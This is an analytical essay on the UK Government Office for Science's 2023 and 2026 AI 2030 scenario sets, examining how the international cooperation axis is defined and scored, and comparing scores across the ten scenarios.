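# International cooperation as an uncertain driver in government AI scenarios

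## How government AI scenarios are built

Government foresight is organised work by officials to consider several possible futures before they choose a policy. It usually produces a set of scenarios, which are written accounts of contrasting futures that are plausible but not predictions. Planners test a policy against every scenario to look for where it fails. Since 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, has written two sets of five scenarios about artificial intelligence in 2030.

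The scenarios in a set differ on a handful of factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can predict with confidence. GO-Science calls these critical uncertainties. They include how far states cooperate, how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is and how widely people use it. GO-Science has published its method step by step, so a reader can see how cooperation entered the scenarios and what the experts assumed about it.

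### Scenarios and forecasts

Forecasters estimate what is likely. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science's handbook for civil servants, describes most forecasting models as ways of carrying past trends forward. Analysts can vary an assumption such as GDP growth to get high, middle and low results, but the model still assumes that the whole system works the same way. The results become less reliable over long periods because the system itself may change. GO-Science illustrates scenario writing, the alternative, with a cone lying along a time axis. The line through the middle is the future in which current trends continue. The cone widens with distance from today, and scenario writers pick several well-separated points inside it.

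GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a paper on the most capable general-purpose models, makes more specific criticisms of AI forecasts. Forecasts often over- or underestimate technical progress, and they can draw on a narrow pool of experts. They may also miss what happens when developers combine several AI systems, or how law and workplace habits slow adoption. GO-Science judged that quantitative forecasts work better alongside qualitative insight.

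In a hypothetical example, a forecaster might put the chance of a US–China agreement on AI testing by 2030 at 10 per cent, and in 2030 anyone could check whether the agreement exists. A scenario writer would instead suppose that there is no agreement, work out what follows for Britain, and ask whether a proposed policy would still work. Though such a scenario cannot be right or wrong in the way a forecast can, it can be incoherent, or so similar to the other scenarios that it adds nothing. Most of GO-Science's method is designed to avoid those two faults.

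GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the newer of the two sets, also gives a more philosophical reason for building scenarios. It separates risk from uncertainty and holds that no amount of data or probability calculation can resolve uncertainty. This claim is probably stronger than necessary, since people do assign probabilities to questions like the one above, and some of them have good records. A weaker claim would justify the exercise just as well, namely that a detailed scenario shows planners connections that a single probability leaves out.

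### From 27 uncertainties to five worlds

The standard method in the handbook, used in GO-Science's *Scenarios* worksheet, crosses two uncertainties in a two-by-two grid to produce four worlds. AI involved too many uncertainties for that method. In June 2023, while the AI project was under way, GO-Science announced in *The new Futures Toolkit is here!* (2023) that it had added a "morphological" way of building scenarios to the handbook. The AI team used a hybrid method, described in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), that combined expert workshops with a systematic check of which outcomes can occur together.

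The team identified 27 uncertainties through desk research and workshops, then grouped them into five broad ones. One of the 27, international cooperation on AI, went into a group called geopolitical context, along with the level of conflict in the world, the choice between global supply chains and domestic production, and cooperation on other issues such as climate.

For each of the five, the team then wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The line between them is an axis.

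| Critical uncertainty (2023) | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual gains; systems respond to requests under human oversight | Early general intelligence that acts alone, sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Big firms control access; training needs a lot of computing power | Many start-ups and open models; training needs less |
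| Safety | Developers deploy systems faster than anyone can make them safe | Safety methods work reliably and keep pace |
| Level and distribution of use | Few attractive products and a distrustful public | AI in many daily tasks and a well-disposed public |
| Geopolitical context | States pull apart | States work together |

Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. GO-Science acknowledges that the two-ended axes are "an unrealistically binary simplification" but says it needed them to reach a manageable number of combinations. The team later scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis, which allowed for differences of degree.

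The next step cut 32 to 13 using general morphological analysis. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) explains that seven factors with six possible conditions each give 279,936 combinations, too many for anyone to read through. Analysts therefore compare conditions two at a time and ask whether each pair could exist together. They reject a pair if its terms contradict each other or if the evidence makes it wildly improbable in practice, and they drop any combination that contains a rejected pair.

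GO-Science's five axes, each with two extremes, give only 32 combinations. Checking every pairing takes 40 judgements, because the axes form ten pairs and each pair has four pairings of extremes. Ruling out one pairing removes eight combinations, because the other three axes can still take any of 2 × 2 × 2 positions.

GO-Science's check removed 19 of 32 combinations, or about 59 per cent. Ritchey reports that the check can shrink a typical field by 90 or even 99 per cent, so this was a mild cut. The office did not list the pairings it excluded, but as few as four would be enough to leave 13 combinations if they formed a chain, each linking one axis to the next. Most of the 40 pairings may therefore have survived, including some that the experts thought unlikely.

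Experts then voted on the 13 candidate scenarios to help pick the final five. They looked for a diverse and interesting set, which left a good deal to taste, and did not vote on which scenarios were most probable. GO-Science also wanted the scenarios to stretch its readers, so it deliberately left out any largely benign future. If most of the five scenarios show low international cooperation, that reflects how the set was chosen and is only weak evidence about 2030.

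Finally, the team wrote a narrative for each combination. Each narrative covers all five uncertainties, describes the turning points in 2025 that led to that outcome, and sketches the wider economy and society.

### One pairing worked through

For example, the check can be applied to two axes, AI safety and international cooperation, which give four pairings: safer AI with higher or lower cooperation, and less safe AI with higher or lower cooperation.

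The workshop experts judged that higher cooperation fits well with safer systems, because companies develop the technology all over the world and safety is easier to assure if states agree on safety processes globally. They also thought that low cooperation fits with less safe systems, though their argument for this was weaker. They observed rather little cooperation and a number of safety problems in 2023, and found it plausible that the two were related.

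Suppose the team had turned these judgements into vetoes. Ruling out safer AI with lower cooperation would have removed eight combinations and left 24. Ruling out less safe AI with higher cooperation as well would have removed eight more and left 16, and in every one of those 16 the safety axis and the cooperation axis would point the same way. At that point one of the two axes would be redundant. (GO-Science's own glossary asks for axes that are independent of each other, which these plainly are not, quite.)

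The team treated its judgement about cooperation and safety as a leaning that a good enough story could override. One of the final five scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, scores 5 for safety and 1 for cooperation. It is still coherent, because a few large firms keep tight control over fairly narrow systems that behave as their operators expect, and this requires no treaty. Similarly, the experts thought low capability went best with open access, yet the scenario in which AI disappoints has the lowest score for both capability and openness.

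Ritchey states explicitly that the pairwise check shows whether two conditions can coexist, not whether one causes the other. GO-Science's experts gave causal reasons for their judgements, and those reasons may be sound, but they come from workshop discussion. The reduction from 32 to 13 is not further evidence for them.

### Dates and people

GO-Science did the research quickly, between April and September 2023, to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. It first published a summary of the scenarios in October 2023 in *Future risks of frontier AI*, an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), the summit discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). GO-Science promised the full scenario report "shortly". The report is dated January 2024, but DSIT put it online only on 28 April 2025. GO-Science replaced the scenarios less than fourteen months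 later, on 15 June 2026. Departments had been using the 2023 scenarios in the meantime.

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the 2023 work through workshops and rounds of review. GO-Science names 29 from outside government. Six of these worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. The rest were mostly computer scientists, AI governance researchers, ethicists, lawyers and medical researchers. None has a listed post in international relations. For the cooperation axis, the team presumably relied on the officials who took part, including some from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

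GO-Science also presented the draft scenarios to 32 members of the public, each of whom attended two workshops. Participants ranked safety above capability, use and constraints. Geopolitics was not on the list, so the results are little evidence of how the public weighs international cooperation.

For 2026, GO-Science formed a joint project team with DSIT and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Thirteen government bodies, including DSIT and AISI, took part in the workshops. Sixteen named outsiders reviewed the work or advised on it, and four of them had also done so in 2023.

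GO-Science describes its 2026 method as the 2023 one with some adjustments. The main change is that job losses, previously part of the axis for use, became a sixth critical uncertainty. With two ends per axis, there would now be 64 combinations. GO-Science repeats its account of how 32 combinations were narrowed to 13 and then 5 for the original set, but gives no equivalent figures for the new one. Four of the five new scenarios are reworked versions of older ones, so the 2023 vote still strongly influences which futures British officials consider. The team rewrote the evidence behind the axes from scratch and also moved their end points, so a 3 in one set does not mean the same as a 3 in the other.

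### What departments do with the sets

GO-Science recommends the same three exercises in both reports. The most common is probably stress-testing. Officials consider a proposal in each scenario in turn and ask what makes it easier or harder to deliver there, who gains and loses, and whether people in 2030 would call it a success. The scenarios leave out new UK government action to make this test possible. Another exercise is backcasting, in which a team describes the future it wants and works backwards, year by year, to the steps that would have to come first.

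In the remaining exercise, officials test a plan against a shock, an event they consider unlikely. One of GO-Science's sample shocks is universal support for the industry's AI safety standards. The office used this example in its 2023 set and kept it in 2026.

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) offers the fullest published example of a department adapting the 2026 set. It started from the critical uncertainties but assumed that AI would be advanced instead of treating capability as uncertain. It then asked how the health system would deploy AI, govern it and get value from it. DHSC also redefined four of the other axes. Among them, access came to cover infrastructure and the dependencies it creates, security covered whether governance can manage risk without harming competitiveness, and adoption included the risk of being locked in to one supplier's platform.

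The cooperation axis changed the most. In DHSC's version, it concerns whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. That is sensible for a health planner, who can influence procurement but can do very little about relations between Washington and Beijing. But it is a different question from how well countries cooperate, because Britain would count as a buyer whether it bought American systems on friendly terms or during a trade war.

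DHSC then chose the three of the five worlds that had advanced AI and extended each further into the future to put more strain on the system. It analysed all three in the same way, looking first at strategic issues such as readiness and sovereignty, then at the effects on patients, care, the workforce and equity. Finally, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, coded the anonymised transcripts by theme, and revised the scenarios. Because of how DHSC selected the worlds, none of its scenarios has AI progress slowing, so they don't test how a plan that depends on rapid progress would fare in a slowdown.

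### Limits that GO-Science admits

GO-Science acknowledges that it did the 2023 work quickly. It warned that the team might have missed evidence or perspectives, and that parts of the scenarios might soon be out of date. In 2026 the office found that its description of disappointing AI was out of date and needed rewriting, because developers would keep finding uses for existing models even if progress stalled.

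Neither set of scenarios includes probabilities, and GO-Science puts estimates of likelihood outside its scope. A step that helps in all five scenarios, which GO-Science calls a low-regret action, is worth taking whatever their probabilities, provided it is cheap. Probabilities matter more for expensive measures that help in only one scenario. A Treasury official deciding how much to spend on guarding against runaway AI needs some idea of how likely it is, and has to get that from another source.

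The 2026 paper acknowledges that it focuses mainly on technology and politics, and so gives effects on loneliness, job quality and education less room than they deserve. It also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it notes that law, cost or distrust could prevent this.

Both sets of scenarios describe events across the world and draw out the consequences for the UK. Britain has some influence over AI rules but no control over the main rivals, so the scenarios mostly present cooperation as something that other states do or fail to do. In its 2026 guidance, GO-Science suggests a partial remedy, asking users to consider how someone in another part of the world would read the same five futures and whether that person would prefer a different one.

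## What the UK scenarios count as cooperation

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has defined the two ends of its 1-to-5 cooperation axis in two different ways. In *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which contains the 2023 scenarios, the axis measures a broad uncertainty called "geopolitical context", which covers whether the world will generally see more cooperation on big issues or more conflict. In 2026 GO-Science renamed the uncertainty "global cooperation" and narrowed it to how far nations will cooperate on AI, and whether competition over AI and its military use will make conflict worse.

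| Set | Low end of the axis | High end of the axis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Partners withhold resources from each other and regulate in different directions; more conflict and more disruption to supply chains | Partners share resources and align their regulations; less conflict and less disruption to supply chains |
| 2026 | A race for the most powerful and most militarised AI splits the world and leads to conflict; AI supply chains suffer disruption | Strategic competition and military AI continue, but nations agree shared standards for governing AI; AI supply chains stay fairly stable |

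Neither report defines scores of 2, 3 or 4, so these depend on the scorer's judgement. Some of the wording at the ends of the scale is also vague. GO-Science did not define "resources" in 2023, but it probably meant money and research, since it listed duplicated investment and a divided research community among the consequences of not cooperating. It also did not say whether "international partners" could include rivals. The 2026 wording refers to "nations" without specifying which ones must agree, or how many.

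### Why a 5 in 2026 is a more modest world

Suppose that in 2030 the United States and China still compete to lead in AI, and both countries' armed forces use it heavily. Most governments accept a common set of safety tests, and chips reach their buyers on time. This matches the high end of the 2026 scale almost exactly, so it scores 5 there. On the 2023 scale, aligned regulation and steady supplies raise the score, but the main powers don't share resources and their military competition keeps the risk of conflict elevated, so it would probably score 3 or 4.

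GO-Science explains that its end points are the extremes that seem plausible by 2030, not absolute limits, so a 1 for capability still means systems much better than those of 2026. When it set them, the office was describing global tensions as the highest since the aftermath of the Second World War. It also expected competition to continue in most or all of its futures, with the United States and China each leading a sphere of influence. A high end for cooperation with little rivalry presumably no longer looked plausible.

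The low end of the scale also seems to have moved, though less clearly. In 2023, a world could get the lowest score through withheld resources, diverging rules and ordinary wars. In 2026, the lowest score describes an arms race over AI itself. If both ends have shifted towards more rivalry, the same world will tend to score higher on the newer scale.

The highest cooperation score rose from 3 in the 2023 set to 5 in the 2026 set, partly because a new scenario is more cooperative and partly because the top score became easier to reach. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that British officials grew more optimistic. Equal scores can mislead too. Each set has a scenario in which AI progress slows, and both score 3. In the 2023 version, governments grow more willing to work together as the effects of climate change worsen. In the 2026 version, they restrict trade in AI inputs and state hackers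 attack often, but good cyber defences prevent serious escalation.

GO-Science nevertheless compares the old and new scores directly. In its list of changes, it says it lowered cooperation from 2 to 1 in the scenario about runaway AI because the race between states is a key theme of the new version, but it doesn't mention that the scale had changed. That scenario did become less cooperative, since its score fell even though the new scale is more lenient, and the real drop may be larger than one point. For most other comparisons, a user would have to rescore the 2023 narratives with the 2026 wording.

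### The parts of the axis

The 2023 axis combined four smaller uncertainties. In 2026, GO-Science kept three of them (AI cooperation, conflict and supply chains) and dropped the fourth, cooperation on other global issues such as climate change. A single score makes sense if these parts usually rise and fall together, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

War is the clearest problem, because the same war can lower the cooperation score by adding to conflict and raise it by making some states readier to share resources and align their rules. GO-Science noted in 2023 that Russia's invasion of Ukraine appeared to have strengthened relations between the West and its allies. Finland joined NATO, and the alliance built closer ties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

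Supply chains can fail without any dispute between countries. The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 affected 75 per cent of the world's supply of hydrogen peroxide, which chipmakers use, and 25 per cent of global production of silicon wafers. Several chip factories closed for months. On a literal reading of the axis, this disruption would count as a decline in international cooperation.

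The supply-chain uncertainty also does not match the wording of the axis. The uncertainty is whether production stays global or moves home, while the end points describe disruption. A country that builds its own chip factories may get steadier supplies, which counts towards a high score, but it may also rely less on other countries, which GO-Science treats elsewhere as a source of danger. In one of the 2023 scenarios, moving chip production to Western countries makes the blocs less reliant on each other and raises the risk of conflict.

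The 2023 team included climate because cooperation on one issue can lead to cooperation on another. Its example was the period after 1945, when states created the United Nations, the Bretton Woods monetary system and a general agreement on trade, each reinforcing the others. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what causes cooperation on AI, and building it into the score would give a world with a strong climate treaty and no agreement on AI credit for AI cooperation it didn't have. The 2026 axis is clearer because it leaves climate out.

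The World Economic Forum's *Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), compiled with the consultancy McKinsey, provides some evidence that the parts of cooperation can move in different directions in practice. It combines 41 indicators in five groups, with data up to 2024. The overall level of cooperation hardly changed from previous years, but every indicator for peace and security was below its pre-pandemic level, while cooperation on technology and climate grew and cooperation on trade was flat. Within technology, controls on the flow of knowledge and critical resources spread, especially between the United States and China, while aligned countries began new joint work on AI.

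The barometer is crude. The Forum acknowledges that some of the indicators, such as life expectancy, depend on much besides cooperation. But the Forum publishes how it calculates the scores, using a simple average at each level. GO-Science gives no weights for the parts of its axis, so two officials who agree on every fact about a scenario could still score it differently.

### Three hard cases

The three cases below are invented. Their scores follow the published wording as literally as possible, with a range where the wording supports more than one answer.

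| Imagined world in 2030 | 2023 scale | 2026 scale | What the number hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies agree strict AI standards and their rivals reject them | 2 | 4 | Who is inside the agreement |
| The United States and China sign a narrow deal on AI accidents while a war elsewhere cuts chip supplies | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | That the two leading AI powers have a way to warn each other |
| A hundred states sign a declaration on safe AI that binds nobody | 2 or 3 | 3 to 5 | Whether any state behaves differently |

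GO-Science's own scores help in rating the allied standards. In one of its 2023 worlds, which scored 2, democracies might agree a way forward, but basic differences with other blocs would remain. In 2026 the office gave a 5 to a world in which allies share safety standards for the most capable systems, but compliance with wider international baselines is only partial. Those allies include the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. States in that world have also agreed limits on military AI, which makes it somewhat more cooperative than the imagined one, so a 4 seems fairer here. Even so, a similar split between allies and rivals is near the bottom of the 2023 scale and near the top of the 2026 scale.

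A score for one year also cannot show which way such a world is heading. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that lasting arrangements often begin locally and spread through overlapping coalitions as trust builds. If that happens, the allied standards are an early stage of global ones, but if the excluded states treat the allies as a hostile bloc and write their own standards, the same agreement is a step towards a divided world.

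In the accident deal, American and Chinese officials promise to warn each other if an AI system escapes its operators' control, but they agree on nothing else. A territorial war in another region cuts off a material that chipmakers need. On the 2023 scale, the war and the shortage both count heavily against cooperation, and the deal aligns no regulations. The 2026 scale is harder to apply. Its low end describes conflict caused by rivalry over AI, which would exclude a war over territory, but GO-Science also lists global conflict in general as a component and cites an index of world peacefulness to support it. A scorer might give a 3 if they ignore the war and a 2 if they count it.

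Whether a low score is right here depends on what the planner is worried about. An official planning for the price of computing power should treat this as a bad world. For an official planning for a rogue AI system, the warning line may be the most useful fact about this world, but the score doesn't show that the line exists.

The declaration changes nothing by itself, so the world's score on the 2023 scale stays the same, perhaps 2 or 3 if tensions are moderate. Someone reading the 2026 scale literally could give this world a 5, because competition persists, nations have agreed on something like shared standards, and supply chains are stable. The 2026 wording contains no test of compliance. Full compliance is evidently not required, since in the published scenario that scores 5, states struggle to confirm that others are complying and increasingly suspect some of cheating.

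Scholars and statisticians also disagree about how much weight to give signatures. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition, under which three or more states coordinate their relations by general principles "which specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions". A non-binding declaration can meet that definition. The World Economic Forum's barometer instead counts actions, such as flows of goods and exchanges of intellectual property, and leaves out commitments "on paper". The Forum's rule is safer for planners because states can still decide whether to carry out a voluntary commitment, and only a few take a continuous part in the main international work on AI. Signatories may also mean different things by the same words. *What Does AI Success Look Like* (2026) calls this "same terminology,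 different values" and finds that the ambiguity makes it harder for countries to align their rules or recognise each other's.

### Company agreements, matching laws and dependence

Companies can coordinate while their governments do not. The leading developers might agree to run the same safety tests before releasing a model, but this would raise neither score, because both axes are about states. In 2023 GO-Science mentioned cooperation between industry and government as a further uncertainty, but left it out of the end points. The distinction is worth keeping because a company cannot promise anything on behalf of an army, and its own government can overrule it. *The coordination gap* describes a difficulty that states and companies share. Competition gives both a reason to hide what their systems can do, which makes promises given in advance less believable.

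Similar national laws are also close to cooperation but distinct from it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. It can come about when several countries write the same technical standard into their laws, or when governments follow an international organisation's principles. Governments don't have to make commitments to each other, and each can repeal its law at any time. The high end of the 2023 scale includes aligned regulations, while the high end of the 2026 scale requires nations to agree. If thirty parliaments each copied the EU's AI Act because it was the most readily available model, the world would move up the 2023 scale but, on a strict reading, not the 2026 one.

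In 2023, GO-Science's table of initiatives under international cooperation on AI included the AI Act and an American statement of principles, even though the Act binds the members of one bloc and the statement involves no other country. More alignment is not always better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both gains and costs from international coordination. It can stop firms from moving to wherever the rules are weakest, but countries lose some sovereignty and some room to try out different rules, and negotiations can drag on.

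Dependence on one power is the easiest of these to mistake for cooperation. If Britain bought nearly all its AI from American firms, it would probably adopt their technical standards, receive its supplies smoothly and have little reason to quarrel with Washington. A scorer going by the wording of the 2026 axis might give that a high mark, but GO-Science gave its scenario of this kind a 1. The scenario's cooperation passage describes countries relying on foreign technology, access that partly depends on geopolitical alignment, and trade imbalances that weaken Britain in negotiations. It doesn't mention an arms race or broken supply chains, which a 1 is supposed to mean. The low mark is reasonable as a judgement about Britain's position, which the axis leaves out.

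One practical way to tell cooperation from dependence is to ask what would happen if the weaker country refused a request. If the countries were cooperating, the stronger one would lose something it wanted and have to bargain, whereas a dependent country would lose its access to AI. Many real arrangements fall between the two, including the technology deals the United States has been signing with its allies, which GO-Science discusses under international cooperation.

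## How much cooperation the ten UK worlds contain

Only one of the Government Office for Science's (GO-Science) ten futures, Augmented Growth (2026), scores above 3 out of 5 for cooperation between states. Four have the lowest possible score, three score 2 and two score 3.

The table lists every score in both sets. "Openness" is the axis that GO-Science called access in 2023 and distribution in 2026. A high openness score means that many developers compete and good models are easy to get, and a high safety score means safer AI. Job losses became a separate axis only in 2026.

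| Set | World | Capability | Openness | Safety | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
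| 2026 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Because the end points changed between the two sets, scores are easier to compare within a set than across them. The 2026 figures come from the headings of the scenario sections, which are more reliable than GO-Science's written descriptions of the charts. The descriptions are slightly inaccurate; for example, they put cooperation in Augmented Growth at around 4, but the heading gives 5 in both the web version and the PDF.

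### The five worlds of 2023

Among the 2023 worlds, the AI "Wild West" scores 2 for cooperation, the same as Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge and higher than Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI Disrupts the Workforce. Its title might suggest the least cooperative world, but the lawlessness it refers to is mostly that of criminals and a crowded market.

In this world AI improves only moderately, and big companies, start-ups and open-source developers in many countries all offer it. Authoritarian states have made breakthroughs with data from their own public services and surveillance systems. They sell AI products at competitive prices, and some people and firms in Britain use them for everyday tasks, though large businesses and the public sector do not. The same products become tools for espionage and political interference, and foreign states steal trade secrets on a large scale. Fraudsters and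 other criminals operate across borders, where governments struggle to hold them to account. Officials are so busy with the immediate damage that they make little progress on long-term rules. Even if the democracies agree on a way forward, the other blocs want something different.

The low end of the 2023 scale includes more conflict and more disruption to supply chains. GO-Science describes neither in the Wild West, which is probably why it scores above 1. States in this world spy on each other and distrust each other's software, but they are not at war.

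Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scores 1, is much closer to the low end as written. Repeated international tensions during the 2020s interrupt the supply of advanced chips. Late in the decade, open-source developers release highly autonomous AI agents, which give states new cyber and military capabilities. After a series of incidents, blocs begin to come into conflict, and governments struggle to deal with the damage together.

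AI Disrupts the Workforce also scores 1, but it is more peaceful. States race to develop AI before their adversaries do, and Western countries have begun to make more of their own advanced chips. Governments cooperate little on anything, including the climate. The risk of conflict rises, but no conflict breaks out. A planner who saw only the two scores could not tell the world with fighting from the one with a trade rivalry.

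In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, governments and leading companies spend the 2020s declaring that they will work together on safe AI, and make some progress on safety measures. Then a large company launches a system that it calls artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Governments cannot agree on how to make these new systems safe, and some people see the power of the big companies as an obstacle to global rules. Cooperation still progresses, but slowly. GO-Science gave this world a 2, but a 3 would also have been defensible because the world contains real joint work and no hostility between states.

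AI Disappoints has the highest cooperation score of the 2023 set, a 3, and was the most cooperative scenario British officials had until 2026. Late in the 2020s governments become more willing to work together, partly because AI has by then done enough harm to be worth acting on, but GO-Science mentions no treaty, shared standard or joint institution. Britain is short of technical skills and may need to attract skilled migrants, which could affect its relations with other countries.

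The 32 members of the public who discussed these worlds liked AI Disappoints best. They gave personal reasons, such as keeping their jobs, and found the other worlds frightening.

### Four of the worlds of 2026

Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows after 2028, scores 3. The United States and China keep competing, though the American lead may be narrowing, and governments use trade controls to limit access to AI inputs. AI is central to military operations, although humans still take part in most decisions. State hackers attack often, but defences are good enough to keep tensions from escalating much.

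Slow Burn scores 3 even though GO-Science describes no cooperation between governments in it. The score seems to reflect a lack of escalation, whereas the 3 for AI Disappoints reflected a growing wish to collaborate.

AI progress is also slow in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Most of the world falls into an American or Chinese sphere of influence, and China is the main supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe. Export controls and a conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of computing power. Cyberwarfare between states is driving escalation, AI-generated content has caused several international incidents, and Western rules have little effect on the leading Chinese systems. The score is 2.

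In Transformation Economy, which scores 1, two American companies supply nearly everyone with advanced AI. Countries outside the small group of technology powers, including Britain, depend on foreign systems for productivity and defence, and may have to stay on good terms with the supplier to keep access. GO-Science suggests that in the 2030s the United States might nationalise its leading companies and restrict access further.

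Take-Off, the other world with a 1, is the most dangerous of the ten. AI surpasses human experts at almost everything from 2029, and GO-Science compares the arms race to the Cold War. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, while China has nationalised its whole AI sector. States behave more recklessly because even a small lead could let a rival blind their defences through cyberwarfare. Rapid automated decisions could also start a war by mistake. Allies still cooperate a little, since the United States gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners limited access to its best systems some months after its own government gets them.

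The order of two scores is hard to defend. Open Frontier, which scores 2, has a split world, an armed conflict and disrupted supply chains, all of which belong to the low end of the 2026 scale. Transformation Economy scores 1, though GO-Science describes neither a split into blocs nor an armed conflict there. Britain is also short of computing power in that world, but because of high energy prices and planning constraints at home. GO-Science doesn't say that rivalry over AI caused the conflict in East Asia, which might be why Open Frontier didn't get the lowest score, but this doesn't explain why Transformation Economy ranks below it. Swapping the two scores would fit the published wording better.

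### Augmented Growth and its limits

Augmented Growth is the first world in either set with a 5. By 2030 AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could do, the economy booms and unemployment stays stable. Countries have three kinds of agreement about AI:

- Allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries, share safety standards for the most capable systems.
- A wider group of states has accepted some international baselines.
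- On military AI, states have agreed red lines that keep humans involved in most uses.

Earlier accidents and misuse had pushed governments to act, and AI safety has become a central subject of diplomacy.

Each of these agreements has a gap. The allied standards cover only the most capable systems, and open-weight models have partly caught up with the frontier, so a model slightly behind the best might fall outside the standards and still be dangerous. States comply only partly with the wider baselines, and GO-Science does not say how many comply or which ones. The military red lines cover most uses but not all, and secret military uses would be among the hardest things to check.

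The most serious weakness is that nobody can reliably check whether a country is following the international standards. Suspicion is growing that certain countries are getting round them, and governments still fear losing a strategic advantage if they hold back. An agreement under these conditions could last for years or fall apart quickly after one proven case of cheating. GO-Science doesn't say which it expects, but it warns that enforcing safety techniques around the world will remain difficult after 2030, which could let dangerous systems spread.

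GO-Science also does not mention China or Chinese firms in this world, though it does in each of the other four 2026 worlds. A reader therefore cannot tell whether China has accepted the baselines, has rejected them, or is one of the countries under suspicion. This matters a great deal for British officials, because an arrangement that included China would reduce different dangers from one limited to Britain's allies.

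It is also unclear how much the agreements contribute to safety in this world. In its one-line summary, GO-Science credits international standards with keeping systems mostly secure, but its longer account gives most of the credit to technical progress after dangerous incidents and to good defensive AI. Transformation Economy is a useful comparison because its AI is equally capable and GO-Science describes the two sets of systems in almost the same words. The two worlds' cooperation scores are 5 and 1, the widest possible gap, but their safety scores are 5 and 4. If agreements between states were the main source of safety, the safety scores would probably differ more.

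Even this world falls well short of universal agreement. GO-Science still treats universal support for the industry's safety standards as a shock to test plans against, and includes it in none of the five worlds. The example is worded identically in both reports, so GO-Science may not have reconsidered it. It also concerns standards set by companies, not agreements between governments.

### What changed between the sets

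Near the end of the 2026 report, GO-Science lists the older world most similar to each new one and the main changes between them. The pairs' cooperation scores compare as follows.

| 2026 world | Closest 2023 world | Cooperation, 2023 and 2026 | Main changes and GO-Science's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 3 and 3 | Use falls from 2 to 1, the lowest level now plausible; developers find more products to build on existing models |
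| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 2 and 2 | Capability falls from 3 to 1, to show a slowdown; more on the benefits of open models |
| Augmented Growth | None; it takes the place of Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 and 5 | New themes: capable AI that leaves most workers in their jobs, and real progress on safety |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 and 1 | Use rises from 3 to 5, because mass job losses need many firms to adopt AI |
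| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 and 1 | Safety falls from 4 to 1, to take in themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI; cooperation falls because the AI race is now a key theme |

The list is incomplete. For instance, it omits a fall in capability from 4 to 3 between AI Disrupts the Workforce and Transformation Economy. It also gives Slow Burn's new openness score as 2, while the heading gives 3.

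GO-Science explains its cooperation score only for Take-Off. In the 2023 version of that scenario, states had tried to cooperate but could not agree on what to do about a company's new system. The 2026 version describes a different kind of failure, in which states are in an arms race.

GO-Science doesn't discuss cooperation in its list of changes for Augmented Growth. Earlier in the report, it says it included this world to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". In 2023 the team worked to three principles, none of which was balance, and it left out largely benign worlds. By 2026 it had seven principles, including one to explore opportunities as well as risks.

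The highest cooperation score in either set exists because GO-Science wanted a more hopeful scenario. It reported no new evidence that cooperation had become more likely, and its account of the present had become gloomier. In 2023, it described recent steps towards cooperation and was unsure whether AI governance would be coordinated or fragmented by 2030. In 2026, it called international cooperation on AI governance "increasingly fragmented", although it still saw some positive signs.

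The reworked worlds are gloomier. The 2023 stories refer to "authoritarian states" and "hostile actors" without naming any country as a rival, while four of the five 2026 stories mention China or Chinese companies. Some developments once considered unlikely have also moved into the main set. In 2023, the Government Office for Science listed "global dissonance" among its wildcards, events it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In that wildcard, states impose export controls, build separate supply chains and disregard safety as they focus on capability. Parts of it already appeared in the 2023 scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce. In the 2026 set, Open Frontier includes export controls, and Take-Off includes both export controls and neglect of safety.

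### Arithmetic on the authors' scores

The average cooperation score rises from 1.8 in 2023 to 2.4 in 2026. The whole rise comes from Augmented Growth, which scores four points more than the world it replaced. The other four worlds, which were reworked, total 7, compared with 8 for their 2023 counterparts. Without Augmented Growth, the 2026 average would be 1.75. The median score is 2 in both sets.

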